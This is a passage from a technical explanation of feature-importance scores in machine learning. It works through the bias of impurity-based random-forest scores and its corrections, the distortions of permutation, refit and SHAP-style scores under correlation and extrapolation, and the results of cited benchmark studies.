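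$$\text{MDI}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j(x_i)\,y_i .$$

The contributions average zero over the training rows, so MDI is the covariance between a feature's contribution and the outcome. For the ten learners, coded 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, home practice contributes 0.3 for those who practise and −0.3 for those who don't. Four learners who practise pass, as does one who doesn't, so the average product is (4 × 0.3 − 0.3) / 10 = 0.09. This is half the Gini reduction of 0.18, because the Gini index is twice the variance.

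The formula also shows that the bias comes from using the same outcomes to determine the contributions and to evaluate them. Li and colleagues' corrected score, MDI-oob, keeps the contributions from the trained tree but averages $f_j(x_i)\,y_i$ over the tree's out-of-bag rows. If a split fitted noise, its contributions on those rows are as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one, so the products tend to cancel.

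### Why recomputing impurity on unseen rows fails

Sending the out-of-bag rows down the tree and recalculating the impurity reductions may seem simpler. Suppose a tree split the ten learners by odd and even house numbers because four of the five odd ones and one of the five even ones happened to pass. Ten new learners then take the test, and two of the five odd ones and three of the five even ones pass.

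The tree's predictions are now reversed, but the two groups still differ. Each has a Gini index of 0.48, compared with 0.50 for all ten, so the recomputed score for the split is 0.02. Impurity depends only on how mixed the groups are, so a split gets the same score whether its predictions are correct or reversed. MDI-oob gives the split a negative score, (2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.3) / 10 = −0.03.

Loecher calculated that a split on a noise feature still reduces the recomputed impurity, on average, by the variance of the outcome divided by the node's number of rows. This is the same as the average gain from a split chosen without using the outcomes. Using new rows removes the advantage of having picked the luckiest split, but the remaining error is largest in small nodes, where forests do most of their splitting on noise. Multiplying the impurity of a node with $N$ rows by $N/(N-1)$, the standard small-sample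 correction for a variance, removes this error. In the example, the correction changes the split's score from 0.02 to −0.04.

Zhou and Hooker solve the problem with an impurity that mixes training and new rows. If $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ among a node's training rows and $p'_k$ its share among the new ones, the impurity is

$$H'=1-\sum_k p_k\,p'_k .$$

$H'$ is the error rate on new rows when classes are guessed at random in the training proportions. The resulting score is called unbiased feature importance (UFI). For the house numbers, $H'$ rises from 0.50 before the split to 0.56 in both groups after it.

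| Score for the split on house numbers | Calculated on the training rows | With the new learners |
|---|---|---|
| Gini reduction | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MDI-oob | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| UFI | 0.18 | −0.06 |

UFI is twice MDI-oob here, and the two are closely related in general. Loecher shows algebraically that with two classes, both depend on the product of the training share and the new share. For numeric outcomes, UFI adds the reduction in error on new rows to the reduction in training error. On average, a split on noise raises the error on new rows by as much as it lowers the training error, so the sum averages zero.

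Zhou and Hooker proved that UFI averages zero for any feature that is unrelated to the outcome within every box that a tree could form. They left MDI-oob out of their tests because it lacks this guarantee. In their simulations, however, the UFI scores of noise features varied more around zero if the features had many values, a weakness UFI shares with permutation importance.

### How the corrections compare

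Li and colleagues built a benchmark that is deliberately hard for MDI. It has 1,000 rows and 50 independent features. The first feature takes 2 values, the second 3, and so on up to 51. The five features that affect the outcome are among the ten with the fewest values. In the two-class version, the probability of the positive class is 27% when all five are at their lowest and 73% when all are at their highest. Each forest has 100 trees and considers 10 features per split. The researchers repeated the experiment 40 times and measured the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen noise feature, so guessing gives 0.5.

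They also used real measurements of 80 molecules at 3,912 places in the fruit fly genome. They picked five molecules as relevant, simulated an outcome from them, and shuffled the measurements of the other molecules. Deep trees could have as few as one row in a final node, while shallow trees needed at least 100.

| Score | Simulated features, classes, deep trees | Simulated features, classes, shallow trees | Genome features, classes, shallow trees | Genome features, numeric outcome, shallow trees |
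|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Impurity recomputed on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| ranger's corrected impurity | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| UFI | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

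With deep trees, MDI ranked a noise feature above a relevant one 88% of the time, far worse than guessing. Recomputing the impurity hardly helped. Requiring larger final nodes raised MDI's AUC from 0.12 to 0.63, a bigger improvement than switching to permutation importance gave. The methods tie in the right-hand column, so plain MDI would work just as well as the others on such data.

Two popular remedies did poorly in some tests. With shallow trees and two classes, ranger's correction did worse than no correction, possibly because such trees have less bias to remove and subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise. Permutation importance was no better than guessing in three of the four columns. Li and colleagues explain that these forests were barely accurate, so shuffling a relevant feature lowered their accuracy only slightly. They report that permutation importance improved when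 they strengthened the signal.

Corrections cannot recover a signal that the forest has not learned. When the simulated features had a numeric outcome and explained only 1% of its variance, no score exceeded 0.54 with deep trees. Li and colleagues write that MDI-oob was best in every simulated case, but in this one UFI did slightly better, at 0.54 against 0.52.

The scores also depend on the set-up. When Loecher reran the classification benchmark with deep trees and 3 candidate features per split, permutation importance reached 0.65, ranger's score 0.68 and UFI 0.78. The small-sample correction raised the recomputed impurity from 0.28 to 0.66. Applying it to UFI gave 0.92, the best result. UFI already averages zero for noise, so the extra factor probably pushes noise features below zero. That makes them easier to tell apart from relevant features but biases the score.

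Zhou and Hooker ran a similar test with 1,000 rows and ten features, where only the binary feature had any effect, which was weak. The table gives that feature's average rank over 100 repetitions, so 1 is ideal.

| Score | Numeric outcome, depth 3 | Two classes, depth 3 | Numeric outcome, depth 10 | Two classes, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 3.71 | 4.10 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| ranger's corrected impurity | 1.54 | 1.64 | 2.46 | 1.93 |
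| Conditional inference forest | 1.57 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| UFI | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.69 |

In the deeper trees, MDI ranked the only relevant feature last every time. All three corrections ranked it near the top, and the differences among them were small compared with their improvement over MDI.

The bias also appears in real data. Zhou and Hooker trained forests on 5,000 people from American census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and added a column of random numbers. MDI ranked that column third. It also ranked a survey weight, the number of people each respondent represents, among the top three, although it has little to do with income. UFI, the conditional inference forest and ranger's correction all scored the random column near zero and ranked the survey weight last. In data on Boston house prices, where nearly all features are continuous, all four methods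 ranked the same two features highest, and MDI was much less misleading.

The bias matters less to an analyst who only wants a set of features that predicts well. In *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, Oh (2026) compared 15 selection methods on 26 public data sets by training four types of classifier on the top 5 to 20 features. Features chosen by plain MDI and by permutation importance gave the same average AUC, 0.862. MDI's choices were much more consistent between parts of the data, with a stability index of 0.85 against 0.52. On 24 further data sets, MDI's choices gave slightly higher accuracy and were again much more stable.

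Oh did not test UFI, MDI-oob or ranger's correction, and turned each categorical feature into yes-or-no columns, which removes the advantage of having many categories. A few noise features in a list of twenty may also do little harm to a classifier. Stability is weak evidence that the list is right, because a bias towards certain features is also stable. For example, a random column with a thousand values would rank high in every sample.

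### A tree as a linear regression

*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) connects impurity scores with regression coefficients by turning every split of a tree into a column of a regression. If a split divides a node into equal halves, its column is 1 for rows that go left, −1 for rows that go right, and 0 for rows that never reach the node. Unequal splits use different values so that the column still averages zero. Least squares on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. In the example of learners and home practice, the intercept is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.3, which gives the two groups' pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2.

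The columns are uncorrelated on the training rows, so $R^2$ is the sum of the splits' squared standardized coefficients. A feature's MDI divided by the variance of the outcome is the $R^2$ of a regression on only the columns from that feature's splits. For home practice, this is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

Seen this way, the bias of MDI is ordinary overfitting. A fully grown tree with 1,000 rows has 999 splits, so its scores come from a regression with 999 predictors, no penalty, and an $R^2$ of 1 on the rows used for fitting. No statistician would trust that $R^2$. Agarwal and colleagues apply the standard remedies in a score they call MDI+:

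1. Add each feature itself to the columns from its splits, so that the model can represent a steady trend without a long series of steps. Use all rows, including the out-of-bag ones.
2. Fit a penalized regression, such as ridge for numeric outcomes or penalized logistic regression for classes.
3. For each feature, predict every row from that feature's columns alone, holding the others at their averages. Use coefficients estimated without the row in question.
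4. Score the feature by how well these predictions match the outcomes, using $R^2$ or another measure such as log-loss.

MDI+ measures feature importance in the new model, which Agarwal and colleagues call RF+, so it does not explain an existing forest. But RF+ often predicts better than the forest. In data on 472 cancer cell lines with 5,000 genes each, it had a higher average $R^2$ on test data for 23 of 24 drugs.

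In simulations with features from four real data sets and outcomes generated from a few of those features, MDI+ identified the relevant features best. Its AUC was often more than 10% above that of the closest competitor, usually MDI-oob or permutation importance, and the gain was largest when the signal was weak. In a separate test of the bias towards features with many values, every score except plain MDI identified the one relevant feature, so that test is no reason to prefer MDI+ to simpler corrections.

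In the drug data, the top-ten lists from MDI-oob and permutation importance, which both score on out-of-bag rows, changed much more across 32 random training-test splits than those from other methods. Each tree's out-of-bag rows are only about a third of the data, so the scores are noisier. MDI+ scores on every row, and its top-ten lists contained the fewest different genes across the splits for 22 of the 24 drugs. A gene already known to predict response to the drug Nutlin-3 ranked 17th with MDI+, 22nd with MDI-oob, 35th with MDI and 53rd with permutation importance. These comparisons come from MDI+'s developers. *Local MDI+* (2025) extends MDI+ to explain single predictions.

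### SHAP values inherit the bias

SHAP values describe a forest's predictions, which depend on noise if the forest has split on noise. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, found that average absolute SHAP values favour features with many values, though less strongly than MDI does. He trained a forest on the Titanic data with passenger ID as a feature. For passenger 42, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value, while ticket class ranked a distant fourth.

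Calculating SHAP values on out-of-bag rows helps only a little. The formula does not use the actual outcomes, so the passenger ID gets credit for changing a prediction whether or not the change makes it more accurate. Taking absolute values prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling. One remedy is to multiply each SHAP value by the row's outcome before averaging, as MDI-oob does with contributions. In Loecher's earlier experiments, this removed the passenger ID's spurious importance on out-of-bag rows.

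His later method shrinks the SHAP values themselves. The analyst splits the data in half and trains a forest on each half. For every row in one half, she calculates SHAP values from both the forest trained on that row and the other forest. If a feature has a real effect, the two sets of values should be similar. For each feature, she regresses the values from the forest that did not train on the rows on the values from the forest that did, then multiplies the feature's original SHAP values by the slope. In a simulation with one relevant feature, the $R^2$ between the two sets was 0.91 for that feature and 0.05 or less for the four noise features. A single forest is enough if the software keeps SHAP values from in-bag and out-of-bag rows separate.

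On a benchmark modelled on Li and colleagues' benchmark, shrinking raised SHAP's AUC from 0.66 to 0.89. Out-of-bag SHAP values reached 0.73 and permutation importance 0.65. Shrunk values no longer add up to the prediction, so Loecher rescales them so that they do. For passenger 42, the ID's contribution is then very small.

The corrected explanation looks more sensible but is less faithful to the forest, which did use the ID. Rescaling moves the ID's share of the prediction to sex, class and age. Loecher acknowledges that the preference for features with many values is a bias only if the scores are meant to describe the data. Someone checking a forest before using it would want to know that it relies on passenger IDs. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no held-out rows and argues that calling a feature completely uninformative is often too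 strong.

### What correlation still spoils

Scoring on unseen rows lowers the scores of splits that do not predict new outcomes. A split on a feature that is merely correlated with a cause still receives a positive score, because it helps predict those outcomes. With unlimited data and the same trees, MDI-oob equals MDI. In the walks example, MDI-oob would still favour whichever of distance and ascent the tree splits on first.

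The other corrections have the same limit. Shuffling a feature breaks its correlation with the causes, so subtracting the shuffled copy's score leaves nearly all of a proxy's credit in place. Conditional inference trees test each feature separately within a node, and a close proxy passes easily. Zhou and Hooker's proof does not cover proxies, because proxies are related to the outcome. Li and colleagues shuffled the irrelevant genome features to break their correlations with the relevant ones, and they list correlated features as an open question.

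Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of correlation using 250 rows and 100 features. Fifty features were correlated with each other, and six of these affected the outcome. The other fifty were independent noise. When the signal was weak and the correlation strong, MDI and SHAP ranked the independent noise above the six relevant features. Correlated features offer similar splits, so a tree can substitute one for another and each gets fewer splits. An independent feature has no such substitutes, so it gets more credit by chance. MDI+, MDI-oob and permutation importance still ranked the relevant features first.

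Scoring on unseen rows therefore corrects one effect of correlation, but this test could not reveal the effect that is harder to correct, in which proxies outrank causes. Every irrelevant feature in the correlated group was as strongly correlated with the six relevant ones as those six were with each other, so the relevant features always had the stronger association with the outcome. In Fröhlich and colleagues' simulation, the proxies that outranked the causes had the stronger association. Splits on those proxies would also improve predictions on new data, so there is no reason to expect out-of-bag scoring to change the ranking.

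## What model-agnostic measures compute, and which distortions remain

Permutation importance, refit importance and SHAP apply to any model. Linear regression is the easiest place to check whether they avoid the distortions of coefficients and tree scores, because all three have simple formulas there.

### The three scores in a linear regression

Let $e$ be the error of a least-squares model on one row. Shuffling gives the row another row's value of feature $j$, written $\tilde{x}_j$, so the error becomes $e + b_j(x_j-\tilde{x}_j)$. Its square is $e^2$, plus $b_j^2(x_j-\tilde{x}_j)^2$, plus a product of $e$ and the change. The product averages zero because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every predictor. The squared difference between two random values from the same column averages twice the column's variance, so

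$$\text{PI}_j = 2\,b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that this holds exactly on the training rows when the analyst averages over all possible shuffles.

When the analyst refits the model without feature $j$, the other predictors take over the part of it that they can predict. The model loses only the remainder, which gives

$$\text{LOCO}_j = b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)\,(1-R_j^2),$$

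where $R_j^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the others explain. This is the fall in $R^2$ multiplied by the outcome's variance, so refit importance ranks the predictors of a linear regression exactly as t-statistics do.

In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $b_j(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$, because learning the feature's value replaces its average with its actual value, whichever other features are already known. Marginal SHAP, which draws missing values from the whole data set, gives the same result even when the features are correlated.

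In the rent example, floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.8. Rent's correlation with floor area is 0.5, and its correlation with number of rooms is 0.4 in the city and 0.3 in the suburb.

| Score | City: floor area | City: rooms | Suburb: floor area | Suburb: rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized coefficient | 0.50 | 0 | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| Permutation importance | 0.50 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.15 |
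| Refit importance | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The permutation score (1.04) is higher than the total variance of rents (1) because the model still gives the shuffled floor areas their full weight.

All three scores remove the dependence on units, as standardized coefficients do, but they otherwise reflect the fitted coefficients. Rooms in the city score zero, although they are correlated with rent. A suppressor such as the berry trader's bowl still gets a nonzero score. A ridge penalty gives rooms in the city a positive coefficient and therefore a positive permutation score. The scores also depend on a predictor's spread. With a slope of 2, raising the standard deviation from 5 to 9 raises the permutation score from 200 to 648.

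### Shuffling creates rows that cannot exist

A linear model without product terms applies the same coefficients everywhere, but a forest or a neural network learns its predictions region by region, and shuffling can move rows to regions where it had no data. If an analyst shuffles the number of rooms across the city's flats, some 25-square-metre studios get six rooms. The training data contain no such flats, so training never corrected the model's predictions for them. Predicting where there are no training data is called extrapolation.

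Hooker and Mentch tested its effect with a known formula. (An expanded version of the paper, with Siyu Zhou as third author, appeared in 2021.) They simulated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and computed the outcome as

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\text{noise}.$$

The features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation was either zero or about 0.9. For each setting, the researchers generated 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times.

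With independent features, all three models ranked the features correctly, including the tie among $x_1$ through $x_5$. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked them above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is 20% larger. The linear regression kept the correct order. In a further test, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but the two features still ranked too high with 5,000 rows when it was strong.

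A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but had a correlation of about 0.9 with $x_1$. The forest's predictions changed only with $x_1$ where there were data, but they changed with both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. A tree has no training rows in such a corner, so it predicts the average of rows from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it split on. Shuffling $x_2$ sends many rows into these corners and changes their predictions, so the irrelevant feature looks important. With neural networks, predictions in the empty corners instead vary widely from one trained network to the next, and this variation also counts as importance.

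*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the ten-feature test. The correct permutation score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.167 at any correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest's scores rose above this, but those of the linear regression and the neural network stayed close to it. The neural network explained about 99% of the variance on new data, and its scores show that flexible models do not always extrapolate badly.

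Linear models can also fail if they include products of features. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted such a regression to Boston house prices that explained about 92% of the variance on test data. For a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the model predicted 6.0, and SHAP assigned 448 to the local tax rate. To compute that value, the software combined the house's features with those of other houses, and the model predicted a price of −1,000 for one of these combinations. The permutation score of a zoning variable was about 220, but it fell to 0.72 when the researchers restricted the shuffling to realistic values. The random forest's scores changed much less.

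### A test for extrapolation

An analyst can check for this problem before paying for a remedy. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests. A tree predicts from the training rows in the final node that a new row reaches. If those training rows are far from the new row, the tree is extrapolating. The test works as follows:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest.
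2. Shuffle one feature. For each row, compute the average distance to the training rows in the final nodes it reaches.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column, which is independent of everything else.
4. Test whether the distances in step 2 differ from those in step 3 by more than chance would explain.

Foote and Krizanc tried this on 500 rows with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which a table of correlations would have missed because the two are uncorrelated.

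The test works poorly with many features, because all distances then become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows, it lost its ability to detect dependent features as their number rose towards 250. Foote and Krizanc suggest first merging correlated features into a few combined ones. A small p-value shows that the forest extrapolates, but doesn't measure how much this has distorted the score.

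Permutation importance has been judged by comparing it with conditional permutation importance, which measures something else. In one simulation, six features formed two correlated groups of three, and two more were independent. Permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first. If all eight features have the same effect, as in a simple sum, and the same spread, a permutation score without extrapolation would rank them equally. The disagreement between the two scores therefore reflects more than extrapolation.

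### Shuffling only among similar rows

Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation in 2008. It shuffles a feature only among rows that have similar values of the other features. To score the number of rooms, for example, an analyst could group the flats by floor area and shuffle the room counts within each group, so that a small flat gets the room count of another small flat.

This removes the impossible rows but also changes the target. In a linear regression with normally distributed features, the score becomes $2b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)(1-R_j^2)$, twice the refit importance. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that under squared error, apart from this factor of two, the two measures share a target for any kind of relationship. That target is the variation in the best possible prediction that remains once all the other features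 are fixed.

In the ten-feature test, the correct score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.167 when the shuffling is unconditional and about 0.033 when it is conditional. Borgonovo and colleagues call the lower figure the ground truth, but each figure is correct for its type of shuffling. Only the amount by which the forest's score exceeds 0.167 is an error due to extrapolation.

Conditional permutation becomes difficult with many features. Few rows have similar values on all of twenty features, so the bands must be wide, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that shuffling within wide bands can still require substantial extrapolation. According to Foote and Krizanc, the original method works well up to about 500 rows but becomes impractical for larger data sets.

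Newer methods generate plausible values instead of shuffling existing ones. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale using the ranks of its values. They predict the converted feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back and convert the result to the original scale. Using ranks prevents values outside the observed range, such as a negative floor area. The generated rows have the right distribution if the converted features are jointly normal, but this may not hold for real data.

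Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) avoid that assumption in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*. Their algorithm shuffles every column separately and trains a forest to distinguish the resulting fake rows from real ones, which the forest can do only by learning how the features depend on each other. The algorithm then generates better fakes from the forest's final nodes and trains again, until the forest can no longer distinguish fake rows from real ones. At that point, the features are roughly independent within each final node, so the algorithm can draw a new value for one feature from the nodes that match the row's other features.

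In simulations with 1,000 rows and ten correlated features, a significance test based on these scores flagged irrelevant features about 5% of the time, as it should. Drawing 20 values per row instead of one made the test more reliable, especially in small samples. The results also depend on the size of the final nodes. In very small nodes, the new values hardly differ from the old ones, so even relevant features score low. In large nodes, much of the correlation remains unmodelled, so the test flags irrelevant features too often. Blesch and colleagues present node size as a way to move smoothly between marginal and conditional importance, so this technical choice also affects what the score measures.

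A clearer way to adjust the target is to choose which features to hold fixed. Burk and colleagues call this relative feature importance. Its two extremes are ordinary permutation, which holds no features fixed, and conditional permutation, which holds all the others fixed. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, Blesch and colleagues found that fixing the season alone greatly reduced the importance of temperature. Fixing only whether it was a working day increased temperature's importance, probably because the effect of temperature differs between working days and holidays.

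### Training the model again

Refitting needs no model of how the features depend on each other, because each new model makes predictions only for real rows. But retraining takes too long when the model is slow to train and the data has thousands of genes. Hooker and Mentch prefer to shuffle the feature before retraining rather than delete it. This keeps the number of features the same, so the two models are easier to compare statistically.

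In a comparison on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high under ordinary out-of-bag permutation importance but low after retraining, presumably because the other features contain much of the same information. An analyst choosing features by ordinary permutation might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed later predictions.

In their ten-feature simulation, deleting a feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and conditional permutation all ranked the features in the same order for all three types of model. These methods also ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower when the two were correlated, although the formula for the outcome was the same.

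### Near-duplicates get almost nothing

This drop becomes extreme when two features are nearly identical. Suppose the city's data contain floor area twice, from the advertisement and from the land registry, and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.99. Each has a correlation of 0.5 with rent, and the model has no other predictors. Least squares gives each a coefficient of about 0.25.

| Score | Floor area recorded once | Each of two near-copies |
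|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Refit importance | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The near-zero scores correctly measure what the model would lose without one of the columns. But an analyst who deletes both columns because of these scores would remove all the information the model used. It is safer to delete one feature at a time and recompute the scores, or to score the group together. Shuffling both columns in the same order gives 0.50, as for a single column. Hooker and Mentch also recommend checking pairs of features jointly, because the joint score cannot be calculated from the individual scores.

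Ordinary permutation importance also falls, to a quarter of its original value, because each coefficient halves and the formula squares it. This helps explain why researchers disagree about the direction of the bias. Hooker and Mentch warn that permutation overstates the importance of correlated features, while Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, warn that it understates their importance. Both can happen, because the model splits a single effect between near-copies, which lowers their scores, while extrapolation raises the scores of correlated features.

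Zhou and colleagues correct the understated importance of correlated features. For each feature, their method drops the others that are correlated with it among rows with the same outcome, then trains one forest with the feature and one without it. The feature's score is the difference in accuracy between the two forests. In data on three types of wheat, kernel compactness had a permutation score near zero because it is a function of area and perimeter, which were also in the data. After the correction, its score was small but positive, and the scores of area and perimeter rose substantially.

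Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method slightly overestimates importance because the dropped features contain information of their own, but the overestimate can be large. In the city example, the method would drop floor area before scoring rooms, and rooms would then get their full marginal share of 0.16, although they add nothing once floor area is known. The correction replaces conditional association with something close to marginal association. Zhou and colleagues judged the wheat results mainly by whether they matched expectations about the kernels, which is weak evidence that the scores are right.

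Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider whether any score can ignore correlation altogether. In a linear model, they regard $b_j^2$ as the natural measure of importance, and the factor $\mathrm{Var}(X_j)(1-R_j^2)$ in refit importance as a distortion. Dividing refit importance by this factor leaves $b_j^2$. For the two records of floor area, however, both numbers in the division are tiny, so the result is as unstable as the coefficients themselves. Dividing also brings back the dependence on units.

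Verdinelli and Wasserman also define the refit importance that a feature would have if it were independent of the others. Computing it requires predictions for implausible flats, such as a six-room studio. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model under squared error, ordinary permutation importance is twice this quantity, apart from scaling. Verdinelli and Wasserman call removing the effect of correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it creates other forms of bias. They recommend the rescaled refit importance as the simplest and most reliable choice.

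### SAGE

Shapley values offer a compromise between giving near-copies full credit and giving them none. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), applies them to a model's error. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in error, compared with always predicting the average, when the model knows only the features in $S$. It then predicts its average output over the possible values of the missing features. As *iSAGE* (2023) explains, the scores add up to the whole improvement over predicting the average:

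$$\sum_j \phi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\bar{y})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(X))\big].$$

Unlike average absolute SHAP values, SAGE uses the actual outcomes, so a feature gets no credit for changing predictions without improving them. SAGE assigns 0.13 to each of the two records of floor area, half of the variance they explain together.

SAGE should draw missing features from rows with similar values of the known features, but Blesch and colleagues note that software often draws them from the whole data set. In a linear regression with normally distributed features and an outcome with variance 1, the first (conditional) method gives the LMG shares, and the second (marginal) method gives each standardized coefficient times its feature's correlation with the outcome. Both scores appeared in the earlier discussion of $R^2$. The table also shows average absolute SHAP values for the same models.

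| Score | City: floor area | City: rooms | Suburb: floor area | Suburb: rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, conditional | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| SAGE, marginal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| SHAP, marginal | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Marginal SAGE gives rooms a negative score in the suburb because their negative coefficient makes predictions worse whenever the model is not given the floor area. Grömping rejected negative shares of $R^2$ as meaningless, and an analyst who uses SAGE software can get them without realizing why.

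*Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against choosing features by their Shapley scores. In the city, conditional SAGE gives rooms 0.08, although deleting them does not make predictions worse. Verdinelli and Wasserman go further, arguing that Shapley values add little to refit importance and take more computation. They object that ten identical features each get only a tenth of the credit, which can make an important variable look minor, and that a feature missing from the true formula can get the same share as its copies that appear in it. The second objection is less convincing, because no data could show which of several identical columns the formula uses.

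Du and colleagues argue that sharing credit is reasonable when the aim is to see which measurements carry a signal, and that refit importance is better suited to selecting features. Their method converts the features into independent stand-ins, scores those, and transfers the scores back to the original features. For a linear regression with normal features, it reproduces an older division of $R^2$. In the city, that division gives 0.17 for floor area and 0.08 for rooms, the same as relative weights. The method avoids both refitting and modelling each feature given the others, but the scores depend on how the analyst constructs the stand-ins.

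### The disagreement over marginal and conditional SHAP

The two versions of SHAP differ in the same way. To explain the predicted rent of a studio when only its floor area is known, marginal SHAP fills in the number of rooms from any flat in the city, while conditional SHAP uses only flats of similar size. The marginal version relies on predictions for flats that could not exist. The conditional version avoids these, but it gives the number of rooms an average importance of 0.16 in the city, even though its coefficient there is zero.

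Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it by intervention to conclude that dropping a feature means averaging over its values regardless of the other features' values. SHAP's original theory used conditional averages, which its software approximated with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages were correct and that it was a mistake to try to improve the software by making them conditional.

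*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that neither version is right in general. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes needs a score that is zero when the model ignores them. A researcher who trains a model to learn about rents may want the number of rooms to get some credit, because it contains information about rent.

A third version uses causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) treats the known features as set by intervention and accounts for any effects on the other features. If developers choose the number of rooms first and the floor area follows, setting the number of rooms changes the expected floor area, and in the city the causal values equal the conditional ones. If the floor area comes first, setting the number of rooms does not change the floor area, and the causal values equal the marginal ones.

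*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as still controversial. Most of the disagreement disappears once an analyst states whether the score should describe the model or the data, but practical difficulties remain. Marginal values can depend on predictions that no data support, as in the Boston example, and conditional values depend on how well the software estimates the relationships among the features.

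### Training rows and held-out rows

An analyst also has to decide which rows to use for scoring. Suppose the features are independent, $\beta_j$ is the true coefficient of feature $j$ and $b_j$ is the estimate. The permutation score is $2b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$ on the training rows, but on new rows it averages

$$2\,b_j\,\beta_j\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

If a standardized noise feature gets a coefficient of 0.2 by chance, its score is 0.08 on the training rows but averages zero on new rows. MDI-oob likewise scores features using rows that each tree was not trained on.

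In the Titanic example, random columns likewise lost their permutation importance on test rows. For the same reason, scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* lists as an advantage over impurity scores that permutation importance can be computed on unseen data. Permutation scores on training rows still describe what the model relies on, including noise it has memorized. SHAP values don't use the outcomes, so the noise feature's average absolute SHAP value is about 0.16 on both training and test rows.

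Held-out scores can be negative by chance, because scrambling a useless feature sometimes improves the predictions slightly. But even a noise feature has a slightly positive refit importance on the training rows of a least-squares model, for the same reason that it gets a small LMG share.

### Noise between shuffles

A single shuffle gives a noisy score. In a sample of 101 flats with exactly the city's correlations, the permutation score of floor area averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10 from one shuffle to the next. Averaging 25 shuffles reduces the standard deviation to 0.02. In a linear regression, the analyst can use the formula instead of shuffling.

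More shuffles do not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 101 flats. Another sample would have different correlations, and a model trained on it would have different coefficients. A narrow range across shuffles can therefore make the scores look more precise than they are. To see how much the scores vary, the analyst also has to retrain the model on different samples.

### Weak models

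A permutation score is weak evidence about how a feature relates to the outcome if the model predicts the outcome badly. Suppose a household uses more electricity on both cold and hot days, for heating and cooling. A linear regression on temperature may have a slope of zero, so the permutation importance of temperature is zero even though temperature largely determines electricity use. Refitting the regression without temperature also gives an importance of zero, because the new regression predicts no worse than the old one.

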